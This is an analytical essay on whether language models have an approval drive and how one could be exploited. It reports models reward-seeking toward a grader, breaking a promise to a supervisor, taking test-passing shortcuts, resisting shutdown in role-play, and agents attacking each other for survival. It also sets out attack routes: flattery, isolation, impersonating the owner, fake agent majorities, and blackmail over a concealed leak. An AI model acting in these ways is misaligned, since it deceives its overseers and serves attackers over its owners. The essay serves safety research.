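Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot's apparent wishes belong to a character it is playing, and that it doesn't settle on a single character in advance. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot claims to have thought of an object. When the player gives up, the chatbot names something that fits all its earlier answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, so it can't have chosen one at the start.

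Researchers could run the same check on the compliment by regenerating the assistant's reply many times from the same point. If the model hasn't settled on a character, some replies should sound like an assistant who enjoys praise and others like one who finds it awkward. Consistent replies would count against this kind of role-play, but they wouldn't show a drive, because a trained habit would also produce the same reply each time.

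Shanahan and colleagues conclude that "it is role-play all the way down", with no hidden agenda behind the characters. But their argument concerns base models, and they say it is unclear how well it holds after reinforcement learning, which may blur the distinction between the model and its characters. This limitation is serious because most people who flatter a chatbot are talking to a post-trained one. They also warn that role-played wishes can have real consequences once a model can send email or use a bank account.

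### Does the wish explain the behaviour?

Interpretationism, a position in the philosophy of mind, holds that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. This avoids the question of what lies behind the character. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) discuss interpretationism as one way to explain how a model can refer to something new. They emphasise that it allows very simple creatures to have desires and doesn't require consciousness or intelligence.

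An interpretationist would say that the praised assistant wants approval if this hypothesis predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do. One concession can't settle that, and the wider evidence is mixed. The hypothesis predicts that models will go along with colleagues more often when a vote is public, as most did in Bito et al.'s imaginary meeting. It doesn't predict the findings that a flat statement sways a model more than a user's firm conviction, or that models agree about as often when the user can't see the reply. An interpretationist could still attribute a narrower desire, such as a wish to fit in at meetings, but the narrower the desire, the harder it is to distinguish from a habit.

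Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act. For the praised assistant, that would mean finding a state that represents the user's opinion of it and showing that this state guides its replies. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a similar method, in which researchers call an internal state a desire if it plays the role that desires play in common-sense psychology. It argues that "ecological worries" undermine this use of interpretability tools even in standard cases. For example, a state that tracks the user's opinion in a set of test prompts might do something else in ordinary conversation.

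### Is wanting approval the same as learning from it?

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder proposed in 2004 that desire depends on reward learning. Roughly, to want something is to treat it as a reward, which means that representing it as real helps produce the signal that drives learning. On this theory, a person wants praise if their brain's learning system treats praise as a reward.

Developers usually stop adjusting a language model's parameters before they release it, so nothing in a conversation acts as a reward for later learning. Under the theory, the praised assistant would therefore want nothing, even if it spent the whole conversation seeking compliments. A copy still in training might count as wanting approval while giving exactly the same replies. Even that is doubtful, because in ordinary post-training a separate reward model calculates the reward without using the assistant's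 representation of what the user thinks.

Schroeder's theory may be right about people, but it separates models by whether they are still learning, and a model that has stopped learning could still pursue approval. Models also learn within a conversation, from the text so far, but that kind of learning needs no reward signal, so it doesn't clearly answer this objection.

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 against a related assumption, that a system trained with reward will want reward. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and the system may never represent the reward, let alone aim for it. If the assistant was scored highly for obliging users who praised it, it could have learned a goal of pleasing them, a goal of looking helpful, or just a tendency to agree when complimented.

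Turner's argument doesn't show that an approval drive is unlikely. One reply is that a system earning high reward in many different situations probably pursues something closely tied to reward, because simple rules fail in some of them. An assistant that had only learned to agree, for example, would do badly with raters who like to be challenged. On this view, an approval drive becomes more plausible as training covers more varied ways of pleasing people.

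### How an approval drive might work in people

Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a detailed mechanism for such a drive in people, which he calls Approval Reward. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (Byrnes, 2025), he treats the brain as a reinforcement learner with a built-in reward function. Pain counts as bad, while eating when hungry and other people's approval count as good. A manager's praise would therefore be rewarding to a human assistant.

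1. She and the manager are paying attention to each other. He seems pleased, and her brain produces a reward.
2. The reward generalises to situations where he is absent. Alone at her desk, she imagines what he would think of her next task, and the thought itself is rewarding.
3. Plans that she expects him to admire therefore feel good while she is still making them. She follows his standards when nobody is watching, and takes pride in doing so.
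4. The reward also shapes which desires she wants to have. She comes to endorse the ones that would impress him if he could read her mind.

The second step is unlike ordinary reinforcement learning. Byrnes imagines someone secretly pressing a reward button whenever they notice a robot following the rules. He expects the robot to learn a desire to be noticed following rules, with a ruthless and deceptive undercurrent. The two kinds of reward have different inputs:

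robot's reward = f(behaviour that the observer notices)

person's reward = f(thoughts about how a valued person would feel)

The robot loses nothing by breaking a rule in secret. The human assistant may still feel bad about a lapse her manager never discovers, because she can imagine his reaction. If he asked her to exaggerate someone's role in a reference, his earlier praise would make it harder to refuse. But she might refuse anyway if she thought of a mentor who hated dishonesty and whom she admired more than her manager.

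Much of this is speculative. Byrnes locates the mechanism in a few hypothetical cell groups in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. He says the details of how Approval Reward works in people are unsettled. His claim that it probably produces rewards thousands of times a day is a conjecture.

Developers haven't built Approval Reward into current models. According to Byrnes, nobody knows how to program it, and almost all reinforcement-learning systems in the literature have reward functions that respond to outward behaviour. Language models still show some of the behaviour typical of Approval Reward, which he attributes to their imitating people. He takes no position on whether that behaviour is fake or fragile, partly because he doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level AI.

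A model could have an approval drive that works differently from the human one. Still, Byrnes's account suggests useful things to look for, such as concern for the opinion of someone absent, and more concern for some people's opinions than for others'.

### Five tests for a drive

In each test below, the researcher keeps the request for the exaggerated reference the same and looks for behaviour that a drive would explain better than imitation would.

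| Criterion | Test | Imitation predicts | An approval drive predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Praise the model in new sessions and under different assigned characters. | The effect depends on the character, and an indifferent one ignores the praise. | The effect remains under every character, though the model may express it differently. |
| Deprivation and satisfaction | Precede the request with a long run of indifferent or grateful replies. | The model continues the tone of the conversation, so gratitude leads to more warmth. | The model seeks approval more after indifference and less after gratitude. |
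| New means | Make clear that the user dislikes agreement. | The model does what its character would usually do. | The model switches to whatever will please her, including refusal. |
| Cost | Make approval available only at the expense of something else the model pursues. | Any sacrifice depends on the character and the wording. | The model gives up more when more approval is on offer. |
| Unfamiliar signs | Let the model discover that an arbitrary signal, such as a colour in a log, means the user is pleased. | The signal has little effect, because ordinary text doesn't connect it with obliging someone. | The model starts working to produce the signal. |

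A trained habit of pleasing users could survive a change of character, because training can strengthen the same habit across many characters, so persistence alone wouldn't show a drive. But a model with only the habit should do worse than one with a drive when pleasing the user takes an unfamiliar method or the sign of approval is new.

A model that is only imitating the drive can pass any one of these tests if the conversation contains a story that calls for the tested behavior. People in fiction grow lonely, change tactics and make sacrifices for their friends, and a model playing such a person will do the same. Researchers therefore need to word the tests neutrally and check whether a single goal explains the results of several of them.

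Cost is relatively easy to measure. Suppose the assistant has to choose between doing a task well and pleasing the user, and the researcher varies the amount of approval on offer (A) and the loss in quality (C). A simple model of its choices is

ln(odds of pleasing the user) = k + aA − cC

Here k, a and c are estimated from the choices. The ratio a/c measures how much quality the model will give up for one more unit of approval. A real drive should produce a positive ratio that stays about the same when the character or wording changes, while imitation should produce a ratio that varies with them.

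Deprivation is harder to test. A released model usually starts every session with the same parameters, so without stored notes, a week of neglect would have no effect on it. It could still have a goal of winning approval that stayed constant, as ambition sometimes does in people. Failing this test would count against a drive that works like hunger, but not against every approval drive.

### How current models do on these tests

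*Do LLMs Have Desires?* provides the most relevant evidence on whether models will make an effort to get what they say they prefer. Models report preferring some outcomes to others when asked to choose between pairs, such as different numbers of lives saved. The experiment let them bring about preferred outcomes by varying the quality of their work, but this did not affect the quality. Quality did change when researchers urged them to make an effort, assigned them a role or suggested that the task was harmful.

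An assigned role affected the work but the model's own stated preferences didn't, which fits imitation better than a drive. But the reported examples concern lives and policies, not approval. A model could be indifferent to those outcomes and still work harder to please someone.

The evidence on persistence is mixed. Jain and colleagues made one model far more or less sycophantic by describing a different character, as imitation predicts. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do LLMs Want?* that personas mattered less in games about dividing money. Most models favoured equal splits, but rewording the prompt to hide the social context reliably made them more selfish. Their preference for fairness therefore seems to depend heavily on the text. Dividing money fairly also differs from seeking approval, so neither result settles whether a wish for approval would persist.

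*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) has the closest existing method for new means. It measures how far models use their capabilities towards a goal, on tasks that involve activities such as gathering information. The researchers supply the goal, so a high score doesn't show that a model has goals of its own. To test for a drive, researchers could leave approval out of the instructions and see whether the model used its abilities to get it anyway.

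The agent Ash's growing concessions looked a little like new ways of pursuing the same goal, but imitation could also explain them, because escalating apologies are common in human writing. Evidence on unfamiliar cues is harder to find because studies of sycophancy mostly use familiar ones, such as praise, expertise and displeasure.

### Emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic has looked for emotion-related states inside one of its models. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) chose 171 words for emotions, such as "happy" and "desperate". They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about each one, then recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories. For each emotion e, they calculated

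vector for e = average activity on stories about e − average activity across all emotions

They then removed the main patterns found in emotionally neutral text, to filter out influences unrelated to emotion. The result for each emotion is a direction in the model's internal activity, called an emotion vector.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one check, researchers changed only the dose in a message about a painkiller. As the dose grew more dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active, according to Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026).

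The researchers also tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by adding them to the model's activity, a technique called steering. Steering with positive emotions such as "happy" and "loving" made Claude more sycophantic, while suppressing them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Agreement and kindness therefore seem to depend partly on the same internal states, so a compliment might make the assistant more agreeable by making its whole reply warmer.

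Steering a model with a "loving" vector isn't evidence of an approval drive, because the vector represents an emotion rather than a goal of being liked. A model that wanted approval should be blunt with a user who admired bluntness, and steering it to be warmer doesn't test whether it would be.

Sofroniew and colleagues also asked Claude to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and gave each activity an Elo score, a rating best known from chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, and formatting data into tables scored 1374. On the usual Elo scale, Claude would choose the first more than 99% of the time. Steering with "blissful" as the model processed an activity raised its score by an average of 212 points, so Claude would choose an activity that had been an even choice about 77% of the time. Steering with "hostile" lowered the score by 303 points.

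The high score for being trusted may not reflect a wish for acceptance, because it is a stated preference, and *Do LLMs Have Desires?* found that such preferences didn't affect how well models worked. An assistant trained to be helpful would also probably say it prefers being trusted, whether or not it would give up anything for that trust.

### Do these representations amount to a lasting state?

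The emotion vectors mostly track what is happening at each point in the text. At the end of a user's message, they tend to reflect the user's emotion, and at the start of the reply, they reflect the emotion Claude is about to express. Across eight test messages, the activity at these two points was barely correlated (r = 0.11). When Claude writes a story, the vectors temporarily follow the emotions of its characters. Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of a lasting emotional state for the assistant in the model's activity.

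Earlier parts of a conversation can affect later ones. In one test, a user said their marriage had been going well in one version and badly in the other, then described the same anniversary party in both. The "happy" vector still differed between the two versions at the start of Claude's reply. A language model can draw on the whole conversation at every step, so it can reconstruct an emotion when it becomes relevant. A compliment could therefore affect how the model responds to a request ten messages later, even if no feeling of satisfaction or its equivalent lasted in between.

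One of Anthropic's results resembles deprivation followed by satisfaction. When Claude faced a coding task with impossible requirements, the "desperate" vector became more active after each failure and subsided once a shortcut passed the tests. Steering with the same vector made such shortcuts more common, so the state influenced behaviour. But a model imitating a desperate programmer would show the same rise and fall, and the task had nothing to do with approval.

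Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that Anthropic found representations of emotion concepts, not emotions that work like human ones. Human fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and motivates escape, and these changes last long enough to shape an episode of behaviour. They argue that Claude's representations change its output but don't reorganise its information processing in this way. They also point out that the same human emotion produces varying patterns of brain activity, so a consistent vector for an emotion seems to them more like knowledge of what the emotion word means.

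Their point about motivation matters most for an approval drive, because Claude could represent affection or gratitude in great detail without being any more motivated to seek praise. Their evidence that nothing is reorganised is weaker, because it rests mainly on the network's computation having a fixed structure. A model with a fixed structure can still weight parts of a text differently depending on what came before. The study focused on Claude's output and did not measure such shifts.

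Neither side of this debate claims to show that Claude feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross don't require conscious feeling or a body. They would accept that a language model had emotions if its emotion-like states caused sustained changes across its processing. For example, the praised assistant might pay more attention to later signs of what the user thinks, or put more effort into the parts of its work that she will see.

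An agent that saves notes between sessions has another way to carry a state forward. If its notes recorded a week of indifferent users, it might try harder to win the next compliment. A model imitating a neglected assistant would do the same after reading them. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by giving the model the same notes while it plays a character who doesn't care what people think. It should still seek praise if it has an approval drive, but not if it was imitating.

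## Would a real drive give attackers more to work with?

It depends on the drive. A system that craved anyone's approval would probably be easier to manipulate than one that only imitates people, but a system that wanted to keep the respect of a few honest people might be harder. Published work covers parts of this question, mostly in arguments about future systems. Where no source is named below, the argument is inferred from that work or from the experiments already described.

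### Identical behaviour, identical attack surface

Suppose two assistants would give the same replies, with the same probabilities, to every possible input, but one wants approval and the other only imitates people who want it. An attacker's first message is equally likely to get any given reply from either assistant. He bases his next message on that reply, so the replies in every later exchange are also equally likely from both. Any attack, adaptive or not, therefore succeeds equally often on both assistants. They have the same attack surface, meaning all the inputs through which an outsider could make a system misbehave, together with who can supply those inputs.

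This equivalence argument is a deduction, but Shanahan and colleagues make the related argument that a chatbot role-playing an instinct for survival could do at least as much harm as a real person under severe threat. Similarly, if an assistant hands over customer records to a flatterer, the company loses the same records whether or not the assistant wanted to be liked.

The argument only works if the replies match for every input, including year-long histories, unfamiliar kinds of praise and high-stakes occasions. Testers see a tiny sample of these, and very different motives can produce the same behaviour in that sample. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes three families of motives that could each lead a model to do as well as possible in training. The model might want the influence that comes from being deployed, or something closely tied to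 it; it might want something else that this influence would help it get; or it might have a patchwork of other motives that happen to produce the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) similarly points out that a well-intentioned model and one that only wants a high score can look identical while a grader is watching.

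So a drive matters to an attacker only if it changes what the system does in situations the tests missed, over longer periods or at higher stakes.

The equivalence argument also leaves out attackers who can alter the model. Fine-tuning changes the computations behind the replies, so two models that had always behaved alike could behave differently after the same fine-tuning. Attackers can do this with open models, which anyone can download and fine-tune.

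### Unfamiliar signs of approval

The simplest argument that a drive for approval widens the attack surface is that attackers could use any believable sign of approval to influence the model, including unfamiliar ones that wouldn't trigger a trained habit.

Højmark and colleagues found something similar with graders, the programs or models that score a model's replies. In one example, they asked a version of a model from late in training for a random odd number. The prompt also included what looked like a stray block of metadata showing that a grader would reward even numbers. Without any praise or social pressure, the model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

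Their main experiment used several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during reinforcement learning and before any safety training. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a certain coding style, and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then calculated

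grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when the grader prefers its opposite

The gap would be 100 points for a model that always sided with the grader and −100 for one that always sided with the other authority. It tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as the user and the developer, the gap stayed small.

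In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, then faced a task it couldn't finish without that tool. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected the late version's honesty far more than the early version's.

Testing with flattering messages would probably have missed this weakness, because the weakness has little to do with pleasing the user. But the experiment doesn't establish an approval drive, because the researchers count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Outsiders also usually can't fine-tune a company's model on invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did. They chose that method partly because models can be suspicious of claims in a prompt, which would make the same trick less reliable for someone who can only send messages.

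A real drive for approval might make a model harder to manipulate with flattery. A model that really wanted approval would have a reason to check whether a compliment was sincere, since a fake one wouldn't satisfy it. A model that only imitates wanting approval has no such reason unless its character is a suspicious one. Whether a drive leads to more checking depends on what satisfies it. If the words "well done" are enough, the model has no reason to check whether they are sincere, and an attacker can satisfy the drive by typing them.

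### Approval withheld

An attacker can also withhold approval. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that since early in human history, approval has worked as reinforcement and disapproval as punishment, and that together they start the process by which norms spread. An attacker could similarly teach a system his own norms by being warm when it bends a rule and cold when it doesn't. If the system's drive for approval were strong enough, it might start offering concessions before he asked for any.

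But current models already respond to withheld approval, even though nobody has shown that they have such a drive. The agent Ash kept making larger concessions to a researcher who rejected each apology. Coldness should also have less effect on a system that can get approval elsewhere. A cold user would have less power over an assistant that remembers a hundred satisfied users than over a companion chatbot that remembers only him.

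### Attachment over time

Memory could make a drive more dangerous. An attacker might spend weeks being good company, then ask for something small and improper. Refusing would then risk a relationship the system wanted to keep. Tests that start each conversation from scratch can't detect this.

An imitating model with the same saved notes might also give in, because people in stories do favours for old friends. It probably wouldn't give in while playing an indifferent character.

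Attachment can also protect a system, because an agent that already cares about its owner might give little weight to a compliment from a stranger. The risk then comes more from people who can build a history with the agent or edit its notes.

### Seeking approval and hiding failures

A drive for approval could also cause trouble when nobody is attacking. The assistant might exaggerate its results, volunteer confidential details to impress someone, or offer a user a flattering job reference before she asks for one. Someone who noticed this pattern could exploit it by waiting for it to happen.

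Hiding mistakes may be a bigger problem. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes discusses a hypothetical future AI that learns roughly as the human brain does, and whose developers make it want the approval of a particular person, whom he calls Hugh. The developers choose whose approval counts but have little control over how the AI gets it. Hugh may approve of honest work on some occasions and of a convincing lie on others, and his approval is the only thing those occasions are sure to have in common. Byrnes expects this to lead to something like an ordinary status drive, in an AI that would lie, cheat and steal to be admired. He also thinks that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because the AI's apparent honesty affects people's immediate reactions.

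A motive to hide failures would help an attacker after a successful manipulation. Suppose he has talked the assistant into sending him a private file. If the assistant wants its owner's good opinion, it has a reason not to report the leak, and the attacker can threaten to reveal the leak unless the assistant sends him another file. An assistant that didn't care about its owner's opinion would be harder to blackmail, although it could still imitate someone with a secret to keep.

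Researchers don't yet know whether such a system would also be harder to correct. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list of research questions from the group behind the grader experiments, puts this problem first. It says the case for expecting trouble is strongest for a model that pleases its overseers now to accomplish something else later. A model that wanted approval for its own sake would have no such hidden purpose, though it might still conceal anything that would disappoint people.

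### What imitation already exposes

A model that imitates people probably picks up more weaknesses from them than an approval drive would add. All seven of Cialdini's principles raised compliance in the Wharton study, including scarcity and commitment, which have little to do with being liked. Human writing also describes people who are greedy, frightened, jealous or in love, and a model trained on it can imitate any of them.

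*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) estimates how much individual training texts contributed to a model's replies. An early AI assistant had role-played an AI that resisted being shut down, and this behaviour seemed to come partly from a passage about a human's survival instinct. If so, a model doesn't need a survival drive, or even training texts about machines with one, to act as though it wants to survive.

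An attacker can also change what a model imitates by changing the character or the scene. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), pairs of agents in a simulated world were running out of energy and could share it or attack each other for it. The table shows how often the agents attacked.

| Model | Default wording | Described as a game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
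| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o's apparent survival instinct mostly disappeared when the prompt called the situation a game. The new wording made the model less aggressive here, but an attacker may be able to bring out the same behaviour with a similarly small change. The published averages and standard deviations are consistent with six trials for each model and wording, so GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, which could still be chance. Gemini attacked in half its trials under both wordings, so it was less sensitive to the change, but that doesn't make it safer.

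Assigned characters can also be unstable, as Sandhan and colleagues found. If an assistant that is only playing a conscientious editor refuses to write an exaggerated reference, a user may get one by asking it to play a publicist instead. A lasting drive to keep the editor's professional standing should survive that change of role.

Adding a drive to a language model wouldn't necessarily make it safer. The model would still have learned to imitate people, so an attacker could try to exploit its human weaknesses as well as any weakness the drive created. A drive would narrow the attack surface only if it made the model resist changes of character or gave it a reason to refuse that it hadn't learned from imitation.

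### Whose approval, and how much is enough?

Human approval drives are selective. Most people care more about a friend's opinion than a stranger's, and some are pleased to annoy people they dislike. In the comments on *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes suggests that the brain represents others on a scale from friend to enemy, and that crossing from one side to the other changes the kind of response as well as its strength, so that a friend's approval is rewarding but provoking an enemy can be too. This is a guess, since he says the groups of brain cells that would do this are unknown to science.

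Byrnes thinks the developers of his hypothetical AI could choose whose approval matters to it, by using software that recognises those people on video. He contrasts this with parents, who can't choose whom their teenagers admire. Praise from an attacker outside the chosen group would then have little effect.

An attacker could still impersonate someone whose approval the model values. Agents in *Agents of Chaos* accepted false claims of identity when they had no reliable way to check them, and if the owner's approval matters more to a model than anyone else's, impersonating the owner becomes more effective. Selectivity therefore reduces the number of people who can influence the model through approval but gives those who remain more influence.

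A drive may also weaken once it is satisfied. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares some unintended AI motives to hunger. Almost anyone would lie or steal for food if they had no other way to eat, but a well-fed person has little reason to. A hungry dog works hard for a trainer who controls its food, but is much less helpful when it finds some spilled nearby. Redwood Research argues that an AI whose wants are already met would be harder for adversaries to win over.

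The essay works this out for an AI that might try to seize control, but the same calculation applies to an attacker's offer. Suppose the developers give the system 99% of the most it could want, and it is 90% sure they will keep doing so. An attacker who promised everything would then have to convince the system that he was at least 89% likely to deliver (0.99 × 0.90). If the system were only 50% sure of its developers, he would need just under 50%, so even a satisfied system could be tempted if it doubted its developers' promises.

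Redwood Research also warns that further training may make the system adapt until what used to satisfy it no longer does. It adds that if some of the system's motives are ambitious and hostile, satisfying the harmless ones could leave the hostile ones to determine its behavior.

It is also unclear whether a drive for approval can be satisfied the way hunger can. Some people never feel admired enough, especially if they want to be admired more than others are. Byrnes imagines a very powerful AI with this kind of drive turning humans into adoring fans, then altering their brains so they could adore it more. Ordinary praise would never satisfy that system, so an attacker could always offer it more.

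### Pride and the absent audience

People sometimes keep a rule because they care what someone would think, even though that person will never know. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes imagines Alex, who greatly admires Hugh and knows that Hugh prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval and could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest. He doesn't, because as soon as he considers the trick, he imagines how appalled Hugh would be.

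Both kinds of person want approval, but they judge their plans differently:

- To win approval, choose the plan that will leave Hugh most pleased afterwards.
- To deserve approval, choose the plan that Hugh, as he is now, would most approve of if he could see it.

The first rule favours deceiving Hugh whenever the deception would work, while the second counts against it however likely it is to succeed. Byrnes takes this distinction from the AI researcher Abram Demski, who applied it to AI systems, and adds human pride as an example of the second rule. He acknowledges that Alex may still trick Hugh if other considerations outweigh the discomfort.

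If the assistant followed the second rule, flattery would have much less effect. The user's praise might still be pleasant, but a plan to write a misleading reference would need the approval of someone the user can't flatter. That person could be fictional, and the user can't win over a fictional character by deceiving it. Byrnes points out that people can be moved by how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character.

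He isn't sure how far to trust this kind of restraint, and in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he debates it through a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says pride may guide people in the short term, but in the long run they need real experiences of winning approval and getting caught. The pessimist's evidence is that people start to behave badly or strangely when they are deprived of social contact or have unchecked power. A system powerful enough to be certain it would never get caught might likewise lose whatever had kept it honest.

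The optimist replies that Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about 30 years, had plenty of power and stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist adds that if the human brain does need occasional social contact to stay honest, engineers might find out why and build an AI without that need.

Byrnes also examines his own honesty. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed, which seems to support the pessimist. But he worries about getting caught even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, and he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public if he is confident that he is right. He concludes that his main motive is pride in being honest and correct. Overall, he thinks such motives can survive a great imbalance of power, but only in certain setups.

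One unusually scrupulous man's introspection is weak evidence, as Byrnes partly admits. Still, the pessimist's objection suggests a method of attack. An attacker who couldn't flatter the assistant into abandoning its standards could try to isolate it from the people who help sustain them. For example, he might become the only person it talks to, or persuade it to stop consulting its owner.

Another weakness is that someone has to supply the absent figure's opinions. One commenter on Byrnes's post objects that if imagined approval drifts from what is good, no feedback will correct it. An attacker could exploit this by arguing about what the admired person would have wanted. Alex can phone Hugh and ask, but a system guided by a fictional character or someone long dead has only its own interpretation, which a persuasive user may change.

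Updating the system's standards from real people's reactions would provide the missing feedback, but Byrnes sees a dilemma. If the updates continue, the system will eventually reach situations in which those reactions no longer reflect what its designers intended. If they stop, the system's understanding of the world will change until what it learned earlier no longer means the same thing. Attackers make the first problem worse, because anyone whose reactions count can help change the standards.

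### A simple model of giving in

An invented rule shows how these influences might combine. Nobody has fitted it to a real system, and the numbers are only for illustration. Suppose a system complies with an improper request when

w(u − d) > 1

Here w is the strength of the system's approval drive, u is the approval it expects from the user for complying, and d is the disapproval it expects from others whose opinion it values. Both u and d run from 0 to 1. The 1 on the right stands for everything else that keeps the system from complying, such as its training to refuse.

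| Situation | w | u | d | w(u − d) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the user's opinion matters | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 | Complies |
| Someone else it values would object | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Refuses |
| The same, but isolation has doubled the drive | 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.2 | Complies |
| The same isolation, with a stronger objection | 4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.4 | Refuses |
| Only the user matters, but the drive is nearly satisfied | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.96 | Refuses |

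The system would pass a safety test in the second row but fails in the third, although the user offers no more approval and the other person objects just as much. Only the strength of the drive has changed, so a short test can miss the danger.

Rearranging the rule gives the amount of approval an attacker has to offer:

u > d + 1/w

With d = 0.5 and w = 2, the attacker would need to offer more than 1, which is impossible. Doubling w lowers the requirement to 0.75, but however strong the drive becomes, the requirement never falls below d. If the system expects at least as much disapproval from others as approval from the user, making it lonelier won't work, and the attacker has to reduce d instead.

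Secrecy is one way to do that. Suppose the system weighs disapproval by how likely it thinks it is to get caught, and the attacker convinces it that the chance is 10%. In the second row, d then falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and w(u − d) rises from 0.6 to 1.5, so the system complies. If it took pride in its conduct, as Alex does, d would stay at 0.5 and it would still refuse. But if the pessimist is right that pride fades without social contact, isolation would help the attacker by both raising w and lowering d.

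The rule can also describe a model that is imitating a character, but w and d are then the character's. A user can raise w and set d to zero in one sentence by telling the model to play a lonely flatterer with no other friends, while making the same changes to a lasting drive might take weeks of isolation.

The rule is much simplified. A real system would probably need more persuasion for a dangerous request than for a slightly dishonest reference, so the threshold of 1 should vary with the request. Approval may also come in different kinds that can't be added together on a single scale.

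### Belonging is a different lever

A belonging drive aims at lasting acceptance, so an attacker would need to convince the system that he spoke for a group it belonged to or wanted to join, and that its place there depended on granting his request. He could do this without praising the system.

Claims of shared identity already affect current models, and in the Wharton study they had more effect than praise. An attacker can get a model that imitates family loyalty to treat them as family with a single sentence. A model with a real drive to belong might resist this, because membership usually depends on a shared history, which is harder to fake.

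The same drive would make a believable threat of exclusion more powerful. A system that loses one user's approval can look for another's, but a system expelled from its only group loses the approval of everyone in it and any chance of winning it back. The threat should therefore work better on a system with one group than on a system with several.

Groups can also turn a system against other people. In his discussion of *Social drives 2*, Byrnes describes Carol, who admires Doris. Doris values something, such as honesty or baggy jeans. When Ella does the opposite of what Doris likes, Carol gets angry at Ella, partly because her anger will show Doris that they share the same values. An attacker could use the same motive by inviting an agent to prove its loyalty against an outsider, for example by locking her out of an account. The agent might have recognised the request as an attack if the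 attacker had made it directly.

The group might consist of other AI agents. A commenter on Byrnes's post about approval-directed agents asks what would happen if an AI came to want approval from a collective of its own copies instead of from people, and the collective's values then drifted. Each copy could keep the others' approval while they all moved away from what their developers wanted.

An outsider could exploit this too. Faking a crowd of human friends requires keeping up many identities, but one operator can run hundreds of AI agents cheaply. If a system gave each agent a vote on what its group thought, the operator could create a majority. Current models may not be vulnerable to this, since the survey of AIs that Meincke and Shapiro tried had no effect. A model that had spent months working mainly with other agents might respond differently, because it would depend on them.

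A drive to belong can also protect a system. If the system were loyal to a group that refuses certain requests, it would have a reason to refuse them too, and an outsider's approval would count for little. But this protection depends on the group, because an attacker who joined it or took over a trusted member's account would benefit from the same loyalty.

### Which properties matter most?

How much a real drive would help attackers probably depends most on whether it aims at winning approval or deserving it. A system that only wants people to be pleased can be swayed by praise, has a reason to hide its mistakes and will relax its standards when nobody is looking. A system that judges its plans by what an admired person would think of them has a reason to refuse even a user whose approval it would enjoy.

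Selectivity comes next, but it helps only if the system can recognise the people it cares about and those people deserve its trust. How the drive changes over time comes after that. An attacker has little to offer if ordinary contact can satisfy the drive, but if it grows with neglect, he has a reason to isolate the system before asking for anything.

A real drive for approval would more likely widen a language model's attack surface than narrow it, because the model would keep the weaknesses it has from imitation and wouldn't automatically gain the drive's protective properties. Byrnes, who has worked out the most hopeful version of such a drive, doubts that an AI trained to want a particular person's approval would learn sincere goodness before it learned to fake it. He sees more promise in pride that grows out of something the AI already enjoys. For example, a person who hates being confused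 may come to admire clear thinkers and take pride in explaining things honestly. He is still unsure how this works in people.

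## What do human studies and specially trained models show about such a drive?

People want approval and company to different degrees. If wanting them makes a person or a model easier to manipulate, people who want them more should give in more often. Psychologists have looked for this pattern since the 1960s, with mixed results. Researchers have also begun deliberately training models to pursue a grader's approval, which tests the idea more directly.

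### Need for approval and conformity

Around 1960, the psychologists Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe wrote a questionnaire about virtues that hardly anyone has. An item might say, for example, that you have never been irritated by a friend. They reasoned that someone who claimed many such virtues must badly want others to think well of them. Crowne (1983), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, wrote that the questionnaire appears to measure dependence on approval, along with defensiveness.

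High scorers should therefore find it hard to assert their independence. Crowne wrote in *This Week's Citation Classic* in 1991 that a series of experiments on social influence had strongly confirmed this. One participant went along with the group nearly every time and afterwards cheerfully described this as teamwork.

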